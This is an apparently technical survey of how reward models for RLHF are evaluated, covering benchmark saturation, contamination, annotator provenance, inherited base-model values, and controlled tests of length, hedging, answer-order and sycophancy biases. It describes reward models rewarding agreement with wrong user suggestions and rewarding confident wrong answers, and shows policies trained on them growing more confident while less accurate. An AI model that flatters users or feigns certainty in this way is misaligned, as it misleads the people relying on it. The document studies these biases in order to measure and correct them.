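A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. RewardBench became saturated quickly. Liu and colleagues reported a score of 96.8 and wrote that they didn't know whether it reflected a better reward signal or overfitting to the benchmark. Starling-RM-34B, which ranked first when RewardBench launched, scores 45.5 on RewardBench 2.

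Parts of RewardBench 2 are now close to saturation too. Skywork's 8B model scores 98.4 on Focus and 96.7 on Safety, but 66.3 on precise instruction following. Future gains in the average will have to come mainly from domains other than Focus and Safety, and the one with the most room for improvement, precise instruction following, has only 160 prompts.

Reward models with equal scores on one benchmark can score very differently on another. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, QRM-Gemma-2-27B and NVIDIA's 70B reward model both score 76.7 on RewardBench 2. On PPE's human votes, NVIDIA's model matches people's choices 64.2% of the time and QRM 52.3%, barely above chance. Skywork's 8B model is similarly weak on IF-RewardBench, which measures how well a reward model ranks responses on instruction following, with 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one. Chen and colleagues report a score of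 0.133 for Skywork's model and 0.513 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a general chat model.

Malik and colleagues found much closer agreement. Across 17 reward models they had trained, scores on RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and PPE correlated at 0.89 to 0.98. But they had deliberately trained some of the 17 on reversed labels, and RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 6 to 73. Any reasonable test would separate models that far apart. A team choosing among the top ten models needs benchmarks to agree over a much narrower range of scores, and benchmarks often disagree in that range.

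### When a related model wrote or labelled the answers

Reward models tend to favour text from language models in their own family. Malik and colleagues had reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen or Tülu each ranked their own family's responses somewhat higher than the other reward models did. A benchmark whose correct answers mostly came from one family would therefore favour reward models from that family. RewardBench 2 reduces the problem by using responses from 20 language models. The effect should largely cancel out in RM-Bench's chat items, because the wrong response is an edited copy of the right one.

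Labels can introduce a similar bias. NVIDIA attributed its 70B model's weak Chat Hard result to answers supplied by GPT-4, and a language model judged all of RMB's preferences. RewardBench 2's Factuality labels depend on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and people only spot-checked them. Models like these also appear on the leaderboard as judges, which might seem to give them an advantage.

The advantage can't be large for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The developers discarded every item on which it disagreed with the label, yet it scored only 73.3 on the remaining items when they evaluated it. This is probably because the evaluation used different prompts, which suggests that a language model's factual judgements depend heavily on how someone asks for them. The labels in this domain may therefore be less reliable than those that a program checked.

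Many of the wrong answers in Factuality also come from language models that the developers told to make subtle mistakes. Reward models caught these more easily than natural mistakes, so the score probably overstates how well they detect errors in ordinary use.

### Contamination and the Skywork case

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, have entered the training data. The best-documented case among reward models is Skywork's. In 2024, Liu and colleagues at Skywork trained two reward models on about 80,000 public preference pairs, and the larger one took first place on RewardBench with a score of 93.8. While they were writing their report, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 of the training prompts seemed to overlap with the benchmark.

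The prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset in which Llama 3.1 405B wrote both the users' questions and the answers. The RewardBench team suspected that Llama had been trained on the test prompts and was reproducing them. Some RewardBench prompts also come from older public training sets such as Alpaca, so both collections may contain prompts from the same source.

Liu and colleagues ran a script from the RewardBench team that searches for shared sequences of 7 to 13 words. They then removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs and released the rest as version 0.2.

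| Dataset | Contaminated training prompts | RewardBench prompts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork version 0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork version 0.2 | 445 | 460 |
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |

The cleaning reduced the number of contaminated training prompts by 92%, but the number of test prompts with a match fell by only 32%. Version 0.2 still overlaps with about 15% of RewardBench. Preference 700K and Nectar, which other teams had used to train many of the models on the leaderboard, also overlap with RewardBench.

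Scores rose after the cleaning, from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8B model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27B model. Both improved in Safety and Reasoning, but the 8B model lost 1.1 points in Chat and the 27B model lost 1.5 in Chat Hard. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs had labels that conflicted with RewardBench's standard for a good answer. This is plausible, because ArmoRM had labelled the Magpie pairs, so the overlap leaked the questions but not the official answers.

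The rise of about half a point doesn't show that contamination is harmless. Ai2's repeated runs with identical settings differed by more than that on RewardBench 2, and Liu and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop the new training runs. A more direct test would compare each original model's accuracy on the 673 matched prompts with its accuracy on the other 2,312.

Cleaning the preference data doesn't help if the base model has already memorised the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave public base models a few solved examples and one question from a test, then let them keep writing past the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 34.6% of the main question set of GPQA, a science test, with the correct answers, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none. The study doesn't cover reward models, but PPE takes prompts from GPQA, so a reward model built on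 ERNIE might recognise correct answers from memory.

### What a decontamination statement should contain

"We decontaminated the data" would be a true description of Skywork's version 0.2, and it would tell readers very little. A useful statement would give:

- the benchmarks and versions that the developer checked, and whether the check covered prompts only or responses too
- the matching rule, with a link to the script
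- the number of training pairs that matched and the number of test items they matched, before and after cleaning
- where the matching data came from, including any language model that generated the prompts
- any evidence on whether the base model had memorised the test
- accuracy on matched and unmatched test items, reported separately

Liu and colleagues published all but the last two items. RewardBench 2 needs the same check. Its prompts were new when it appeared, but they have been public since 2025, so a dataset collected after that could contain them.

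### What the benchmarks leave out

Specialised benchmarks fill some of the gaps. M-RewardBench covers other languages, and PRMBench covers individual reasoning steps. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers text mixed with images, *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers law, and *UXBench Pro* (2026) covers the preferences of individual users.

The general benchmarks mostly test whether scores rank responses correctly. Apart from the margins in Ties and a few of PPE's secondary measures, they don't show how widely scores spread over one policy's responses or whether a score gap corresponds to a real probability. None of the tests includes training a policy against the reward model. Accuracy predicts the results of RLHF less reliably than those of best-of-N sampling.

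All mistakes count equally within a domain. One wrong answer in Factuality contains a made-up "bat-smacking bonus" in cricket, and failing to catch it lowers a reward model's score as much as failing to catch a dangerous error in medical advice would.

RewardBench 2's Safety score can't show whether a reward model favours refusals too much. Malik and colleagues describe each item as having one response that declines and three that comply, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would get a perfect score. In one item, the only response marked correct is a refusal to help build a homemade tattoo gun, and some developers would dispute that marking. RM-Bench's 157 harmless prompts test for excessive refusal, but a card that gives only an average doesn't show the result on them.

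The responses in these benchmarks are also getting old. RewardBench 2 uses responses from language models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and PPE's repeated samples come from smaller models of the same period. A policy in late 2026 makes fewer and different mistakes, so a reward model's accuracy on the old responses may not predict its accuracy on new ones. Frick and colleagues point out that PPE's developers can collect new votes from Chatbot Arena at any time, which would update the human preference pairs and remove most items that may have leaked.

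## Whose preferences and which data shaped the scores?

A benchmark score describes how a reward model did on the benchmark's own prompts. Someone with different prompts needs to know which cases went into making the model, which is its distribution coverage. A release can document this in four parts:

- the prompts: their topics, languages, length and number of conversation turns
- the responses: which language models wrote them
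- the judges: whether they were people or language models, what instructions they had and how often they agreed
- the base model: the exact language model from which the developer started

The first three items on the list describe the preference data. The base model is included because it influences how the reward model scores text that the preference data doesn't cover.

### Prompts outside the data

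*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's successor to HelpSteer2 in far more detail than any of the seven model cards does. Of the dataset's 40,476 comparisons, 46% are on general topics, 22% on code, 20% in languages other than English, and 12% on science and mathematics. The multilingual part covers 13 languages, but not Arabic or Hindi. Chinese makes up 30% of it and Polish 2.2%, or about 180 comparisons. A reward model trained on this data will still score Arabic text, but the scores depend on how well the model transfers judgements from other languages, and no annotator checked that.

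Even when the data covers a topic, annotators may have judged it by a different standard from the user's. NVIDIA's guidelines asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code was correct. A reward model trained only on the code comparisons picked the correct program in 54.8% of the coding items in JudgeBench, a test with objectively right and wrong responses, where guessing gets 50%. A model trained only on the science and mathematics comparisons got 66.7%. JudgeBench has only 42 coding items, so chance could explain the gap, but the code-only model also scored lower on RM-Bench's code items, with 65.5% against 68.5%. Wang and colleagues suspect the guidelines are the cause, since both benchmarks count only correctness. This reward model might suit a team that wants readable code, but the team couldn't tell that from the description "22% code".

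A reward model can do well on kinds of prompts that are missing from its preference data. NVIDIA's team removed unsafe prompts and responses from the dataset, yet the scalar reward models they trained on it got between 88% and 94.5% of RM-Bench's safety items right. This is probably because Meta had already trained their base model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, as an assistant. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. It compares reward models that were trained on the same preference data but started from different versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Starting from the raw pretrained version gave 64.7% on RewardBench's Safety category, and starting from the Instruct version gave 84.6%. If a model card says only "Llama 3.1 8B", readers can't tell which version was used.

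### Responses from other models

Seventeen language models generated the responses in HelpSteer3-Preference, including Gemma 2, Mistral Large 2 and Phi 3. The team chose models that were popular in August 2024 and whose terms allowed commercial reuse, so the data contains no responses from GPT-4 or Claude. The average response is 1,695 characters long.

This data contains few texts like a ten-page report or a long argument with one subtle error. When a policy writes such text, the reward model may rely on features that happened to separate better from worse responses in 2024, such as tidy formatting. Because two different models answered each prompt, the reward model can also learn to recognise the stronger model's style, which is of little use for ranking a single policy's responses in RLHF.

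A release can report the share of responses that came from each language model, and the share of pairs in which one model wrote both responses. From the second number, a team could estimate how much of the reward model's training data resembled the comparisons it will make when it is used to train a language model.

### What "human" can mean on a card

More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on HelpSteer3-Preference. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, managed the annotators for the English parts, and Translated, a translation company, managed those for the multilingual part. Three to five people judged each comparison. They could search the internet but not use language models.

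Skywork used a different procedure for the human labels behind its V2 models. Annotators could consult search engines and language models, and they used a language model to check code by running it. They had to make the final judgement themselves, and Skywork counts the result as human annotation. Despite this difference in procedure, both developers could truthfully describe their labels as "human" on a model card.

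Skywork also measured how much such details matter. The same annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions, and the team trained a reward model on each. The starting model averaged 71.0 across benchmarks.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
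| Also the full protocol, with search and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before relabelling, results from the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could be noise, but the last gain is too large to be. Skywork acknowledges that annotators who follow fixed criteria for each prompt may not express minority preferences.

Skywork drew its preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, but people saw only a small part of the data. They took part only in the first stage, which produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, language models and reward models did all the filtering. One filter kept a pair without relabelling it whenever the judgment of Skywork's current best reward model matched the label. That step would miss any error shared by the label and the reward model.

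The usual figure for agreement between judges also needs context. HelpSteer3-Preference reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But NVIDIA's team calculated this after keeping only the three ratings that agreed most for each comparison and dropping comparisons where those three still differed widely. This filtering removes careless ratings, but also questions on which thoughtful people disagree. Reporting kappa before filtering, along with the share of comparisons dropped, would show users how much the judges originally disagreed.

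Annotation vendors can also affect the scores. Scale AI's annotators mostly expressed clear preferences, while Translated's often rated the responses as nearly equal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the responses differed less in quality. A reward model trained on preference strength would reflect this difference in its scores.

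### Do ratings express preferences?

High agreement would mean little if the annotators had no real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings in RLHF data express no genuine preference. They rely mainly on sixty years of survey research, along with some data from two existing datasets. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random between interviews. Later research found that people often answer to be cooperative, or form a view on the spot from the wording of the question.

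Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four kinds: those with no preference behind them, preferences made up on the spot, mistakes in doing the task, and genuine preferences. They propose checking whether an annotator gives the same answer when an item reappears later with different wording or in a different order. But an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "comforting" will pass all of these checks while rating something the developer didn't ask about.

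Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had rated two very similar items on a 100-point scale. The ratings differed by 15 points or more in 20% of 683 such cases in PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, and in 36% of 673 cases in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. The PluriHarms cases come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the prompts differed in meaning. One PRISM annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 conflicts over identical text and attributed 25 (57%) to the absence of any preference. They selected those 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the 57% is not an estimate for ratings in general.

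In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average, and removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the data more permissive. But someone who rates almost everything as very harmful will automatically look consistent, so filtering for consistency may partly select strict annotators. The study does not establish whether filtering makes a better reward model.

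Reward models usually learn from comparisons, which may be easier than scoring one item on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Their worry that preferences may be unstable applies most to value-laden questions. A developer could test this cheaply by showing a few hundred pairs to the same annotators twice, then publish how often they reversed their choices on each topic.

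### Errors that raters share

Collecting more labels reduces the effect of annotators' errors if those errors are independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers what happens if the errors are correlated. The paper presents an argument and a plan for testing it, but no data from raters.

They start from working conditions. People employed by the same vendor may share long hours, low pay and repeated exposure to distressing text. Under strain, they might come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the labels comes from people in this state, and it raises their probability of choosing the comforting response by $\delta$. The probability in the whole dataset then moves from $p_0$ to

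$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even choice becomes 53% to 47% in favor of the comforting response. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not change this three-point shift. A Bradley-Terry model fitted exactly to these labels scores the comforting response 0.12 higher. Under the RLHF formula with $\beta = 0.1$, that difference multiplies the odds of the comforting response by about 3.3.

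Shared conditions also make the data less informative than its size suggests. If $N$ raters work in groups of $n$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between raters in the same group, the effective number of independent raters is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with $\rho = 0.1$, this gives an effective sample size of about 48. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these values for illustration, and nobody has directly measured $\rho$ among RLHF annotators.

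If exposure to distressing material makes raters prefer validating responses, ordinary quality control would miss the bias, because raters who share it agree with each other. A test on held-out labels from the same people would miss it too. It is less certain that raters develop this bias. Most of the evidence on psychological strain comes from content moderation, and it is unclear how often people who rank chatbot responses work under similar conditions. The most direct test would check whether a rater's preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing material, but only companies and their vendors have the records this requires. The planned pilot study, on three public versions of one language model, would only check whether the proposed measures work.

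A developer with anonymous rater codes could estimate $\rho$ from its own data. Publishing the number of labels by vendor, region and month would also let outsiders look for sudden shifts.

### Values inherited from the base model

Some of a reward model's preferences may come from pretraining rather than from its annotators. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, study this with exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as the answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Earlier work applied this method to two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma ranked versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama ranked versions of "Freedom" highest.

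To test the pattern more widely, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They tested ten leading reward models on these questions, including Skywork's 8B v0.2 and LxzGordon's URM. To save computation, they scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to study values. One dictionary separates words about agency, such as "success" and "ability", from words about communion, such as "love" and "family".

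For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, around 0.4 standard deviations. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words in their top ten. Among tokens that both vocabularies share, their top ten held on average 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

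The same contrast was already present in the language models. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to each word, and found the pattern in both the instruction-tuned and the raw pretrained versions. They also gave every token a score for how strongly Llama favours it over Gemma:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability under Gemma and $q$ is its probability under Llama. The first factor keeps tokens that neither model would produce from dominating the list. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, at sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

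The strongest evidence comes from controlled runs in which the team trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings, saving a copy every 1,000 steps. On Skywork's v0.2 data, about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed during the first third of training, but did not close. In further runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback, more data weakened the effect, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to offset most of the difference between Llama and Gemma. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than Gemma's, and still differed from the other two at 106,000 pairs.

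HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and Skywork's v0.2 collection all have fewer than 100,000 pairs. The threshold may not hold for larger base models, other values or other kinds of preference data, so it is better treated as a warning than a rule. Christian and colleagues also tested very short answers and did not train a policy on the scores. Their results show that the base model affects how a reward model ranks words, but not how much a chatbot's advice would change.

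The KL penalty doesn't protect against this, because it only keeps the policy near its own starting model. Averaging several reward models won't help much either if they share a base. In December 2024, Llama 3 models were the base for about half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench, according to Ahrabian and colleagues. Habit may explain some of that, because when the team trained reward models from 40 base models on the same preference data, the best alternative of similar size beat the Llama default by 3% to 14% on RewardBench.

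### The chain behind a release

A release that names its base model and datasets can still leave out the models and data used to make them. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) introduces ModSleuth, a system for tracing these earlier sources. An AI agent reads a release's papers, cards and code, lists every model and dataset that contributed, and repeats the search for each one. The paper applies ModSleuth to Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3, four language model releases with unusually full documentation.

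ModSleuth found 1,060 dependencies that a second language model confirmed against the sources. Some chains of dependencies were eight links long, and at least three-quarters of each release's dependencies came from outside the organisation that published it. In 350 cases from a wider count of 1,654, developers used an upstream model or dataset to generate, filter or otherwise process training data. Only 28 dependencies involved starting from another model's weights, the kind recorded in a model card's base-model field.

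NVIDIA built the generative reward model for Nemotron 3 Super from much the same models and data as the one for Nemotron 3 Nano, including Qwen3 and HelpSteer3. Seventeen language models wrote the responses in HelpSteer3, and annotators from two vendors annotated them. To learn all this, a reader has to combine the Nemotron paper, the reward model's card and the documentation of the preference data.

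Skywork's V2 series builds on the same data sources as the 2024 reward models described earlier, because its seed data was the v0.2 collection. Skywork found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model or very similar training data.

Adhikesaven and colleagues report that developers hadn't known about some of their own models' dependencies. SmolLM3, for example, was trained on mathematical web pages selected by a classifier, which was itself trained on labels from Llama 3 70B. SmolLM3's model card doesn't mention Llama, whose licence restricts using its output to improve other language models.

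The audit counts only the dependencies that developers have declared somewhere, so its totals are lower bounds. A secretive developer will appear to have few dependencies, and comparing totals between releases would make open developers look worse.

### A coverage statement in numbers

A developer could publish most of the following even where a contract forbids releasing the preference data:

- **Prompts:** the number of pairs by topic, language, number of turns and length, including the main combinations
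- **Responses:** the share from each language model, their lengths, and the share of pairs in which one model wrote both
- **Judges:** the share of labels from people alone, from people with a language model's help and from language models alone; the number of judges by vendor and region; agreement before and after filtering; and how often judges reversed themselves on repeated pairs
- **Base model:** the exact version, and every model that generated, selected or labelled the preference data

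Suppose a company runs a tutoring service in Spanish and is considering a reward model that NVIDIA trained on HelpSteer3-Preference. The company's entries in this table are invented. The dataset's figures for turns, length and agreement describe its multilingual part.

| | Preference data | The company's use |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | About 810 of 40,476 comparisons (2%) | All conversations |
| Earlier turns | Mean 4.0, standard deviation 5.1 | 12 |
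| Response length | Mean 1,157 characters, standard deviation 1,062 | 4,000 characters |
| Response writers | 17 models available in 2024 | One policy from 2026 |
| Judges | Fluent speakers, kappa 0.86 after filtering | Teachers |
| Base model | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | A Qwen model as the policy |

The company's typical response is 2.7 standard deviations longer than the average in the data, and it comes later in the conversation. The data may contain no Spanish comparison that is both this long and this late. Separate averages for length and position can't show whether one exists, so the statement should include combinations of language, length and position.

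The company can then check the reward model on its own material. If teachers compare 200 pairs of responses from the company's policy and the reward model agrees with them on 140, its accuracy is 70%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The check would cost $200 to $2,000 at Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 per human label.

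## Does the model reward length, style or flattery?

A policy can write more, sound more confident or agree with the user without giving better answers, so anyone using the reward model needs to know how much each of these affects the score.

### Why a correlation with length proves little

The easiest check is to score many responses and correlate the scores with response length. But a positive correlation may be harmless, because a longer answer sometimes includes a step or caveat that a shorter one lacks. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that preferring the longer answer matches about 57% of human votes on Chatbot Arena. It also cites two methods that each reduced the influence of length on a reward model but more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators had favoured the longer response.

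Pooling responses to different prompts makes the correlation even harder to interpret, because the Bradley-Terry loss lets a reward model add a different constant to its scores for each prompt. Suppose a model scores every response to an essay prompt highly. Essays are long, so length and reward will correlate, even if the model ignores length when it compares two essays. Best-of-N sampling and RLHF compare responses to the same prompt, so the constant doesn't affect them.

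A controlled test avoids these problems. The tester takes a correct response $y^+$, makes a version $y^+_f$ that differs only in the feature $f$, and compares each with an incorrect response $y^-$:

$$\text{gap}_f = P\big[r(x, y^+_f) > r(x, y^-)\big] - P\big[r(x, y^+) > r(x, y^-)\big]$$

A gap near zero means the feature rarely changes which answer wins. A negative gap means the reward model penalises the feature heavily enough to choose wrong answers because of it. A positive gap means the feature helps the correct answer win, and it would presumably help a wrong answer in the same way.

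### Newer reward models penalise long answers

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind on five reward models. Three are from Skywork's V2 series, one is Ai2's RM-RB2, and the fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa.

For the length test, the team had Llama 3.1 8B attempt school mathematics problems 100 times each. They kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same language model then rewrote the correct solutions more verbosely, averaging 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column shows the rank correlation between length and reward on a different set of responses, from RewardBench 2.

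| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Gap (points) | Length–reward correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.61 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 0.47 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 0.30 |
| Ai2 RM-RB2, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 0.37 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.27 |

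The DeBERTa model has the familiar bias towards long answers. It does well on verbose answers only because of this bias, and it can't tell a correct solution from an incorrect one when the two are about the same length. The four newer models favour short answers, which Fein and colleagues attribute to their developers overcorrecting when they curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity.

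In all four newer models, length nevertheless correlates positively with reward. A team that looked only at the correlation might add a length penalty and make the real problem worse. The two measurements use different prompts, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But when Fein and colleagues compared responses to the same open-ended prompt, the correlations for these four models were only between −0.06 and 0.13.

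A reward model can reasonably score padded text lower, and an 8B model that triples the length of a solution probably adds a lot of padding. But the penalty sometimes outweighs correctness. The test also covers only school mathematics, where a short answer can be complete, so it can't show how these models score long medical or legal answers.

### Hedging, answer order and agreement

The remaining controlled tests use four sets of questions with known answers, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The sets range in size from 738 to 13,542 test questions.

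To test hedging, the team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. A sensible reward model that can do the task would rank the versions like this:

$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

The five reward models often broke this order. On average, hedging a correct answer made it beat a plainly stated wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often. The penalty for hedging depended little on whether the reward model could answer the question. Even on questions it got wrong, Skywork's Llama-based model scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version 87% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset. Training a policy on these scores would reward it for sounding certain whether or not it was right.

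To test answer order, the team listed the options in the user's question and moved the correct one from first place to last. The DeBERTa model did better when the correct option came last, while the newer models generally did better with it first. The size of the effect depended heavily on the subject. For Skywork's Llama-based model, the difference was 24 points in mathematics and no more than about 3 points on the other three datasets.

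Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. To test one form of it, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model had answered correctly, then added a sentence to the user's message suggesting an answer. If the suggestion was wrong, an unbiased reward model should never score it above the correct answer.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | Effect of answer order in mathematics (points) | Sides with a wrong suggestion | Sides with a right suggestion |
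|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 | 37.2 | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 30.6 | 4.4 | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 23.1 | 7.5 | 24% | 96% |
| Ai2 RM-RB2, Llama 8B | 22.6 | 18.2 | 58% | 100% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 27.1 | 24.3 | 31% | 89% |

Ai2's model tends to side with the user whether the suggestion is right or wrong, which is the pattern expected from sycophancy. The DeBERTa model sided with a right suggestion only 60% of the time, on questions it had already answered correctly, so the extra sentence probably makes its scores less reliable. A release that reported only the rate for wrong suggestions would make the two models look almost the same. The test covers only agreement about facts, and a reward model could behave differently when a user wants praise for a weak poem or support for a bad decision.

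### Sensitivity to one model's writing style

Fein and colleagues also asked whether reward models favour text that resembles the output of a particular language model. For each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, they computed its log-probability under language model $m$, divided by its length in bytes, and subtracted the median of the same quantity over a panel of nine other language models:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = \frac{\log P_m(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)} - \operatorname*{median}_{p \ne m} \frac{\log P_p(y \mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}$$

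A high value means the text is more typical of $m$ than of the other models. The team correlated this value with reward over 4,800 responses to prompts from real users. The average correlation was weak, about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Skywork's Llama-based model gave lower scores to text typical of Llama 2 7B, with a correlation of −0.21.

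This is the weakest evidence in the study, because the test doesn't control for quality. Qwen2.5 7B is a better language model than Llama 2 7B, so text that resembles its output may simply be better. A controlled test would compare the scores of several language models' paraphrases of the same correct answer.

### Which biases a simple correction removes

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove each bias without retraining. The team took the internal vector $h$ from which a reward model computes its score, averaged it over responses with the feature, averaged it over matched responses without it, and scaled the difference to length one. That gives a direction $p$ that stands for the feature. They then removed the part of $h$ that lies along $p$ before computing the score:

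$$h' = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

This worked well for hedging: the penalty, which had averaged 22.6 points, fell to within 4 points of zero for every reward model. It mostly worked for length too. Ai2's model went from choosing the verbose correct answer 56% of the time to 76%, with no loss on concise answers, but the improvement for Skywork's Llama-based model was too small to be significant. The effect of answer order shrank in some cases and barely changed in others.

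The correction did not work for sycophancy. With Ai2's model, on one dataset, it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 50% to 36%. But when the reward model was wrong and the user was right, the model agreed with the user only 37% of the time, down from 83%. On mathematics questions, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%. These models seem to represent agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong in similar ways. A linear classifier trained to separate the two cases scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team expects writing style to be hard to correct this way as well, because style is mixed up with content and its effect varies by prompt.

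None of the corrections lowered any reward model's RewardBench 2 score by more than 2.3 points. But these scores don't show that removing the hedging direction from one of the Skywork models reduced the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses from 20.2 to 5.2. In RLHF with $\beta$ unchanged, this would be like making the KL penalty almost four times as strong. A developer who releases a corrected reward model should therefore publish the spread of its scores before and after the correction.

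### How correcting one bias can strengthen another

Even if a developer successfully removes the reward for one feature, training may push the policy towards another unwanted feature. Lamparth and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Fein's, call this reward bias substitution.

Suppose, in a simplified case, that a reward model's score is length plus confidence, each measured in standard deviations, and that neither is related to quality. In the policy's responses before training, the two features follow a normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. Under the RLHF formula with $\beta = 1$, training moves the average of each feature to $1 + \rho$. If the developer removes length from the score, training instead moves the averages to $\rho$ for length and 1 for confidence.

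| Correlation $\rho$ in the policy's responses | Length, before → after correction | Confidence, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 → −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 → 0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 → 0.5 | 1.5 → 1.0 |

In the top row, longer responses tend to be more hedged, so removing the reward for length doubles the policy's confidence. In the bottom row, the same correction makes the policy less confident. All three rows use the same reward model, so no test of it on a fixed set of responses can show which row applies to a given user.

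Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version. They construct four starting policies for which every test on fixed data gives the same result, even if the tester knows the true quality of each response. Training with the corrected reward leads to a different outcome for each policy: a clean success, a success with a side effect, a substitution that lowers quality, and an overcorrection. Measuring the trained policies is enough to distinguish these outcomes.

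The team also showed the problem in actual training. They trained Llama 3.2 3B against Skywork's Llama-based V2 reward model and subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in a response. Each column averages four runs.

| | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
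| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, and the multiple-choice test showed no harm. But the policy got more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly higher confidence in its answers. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

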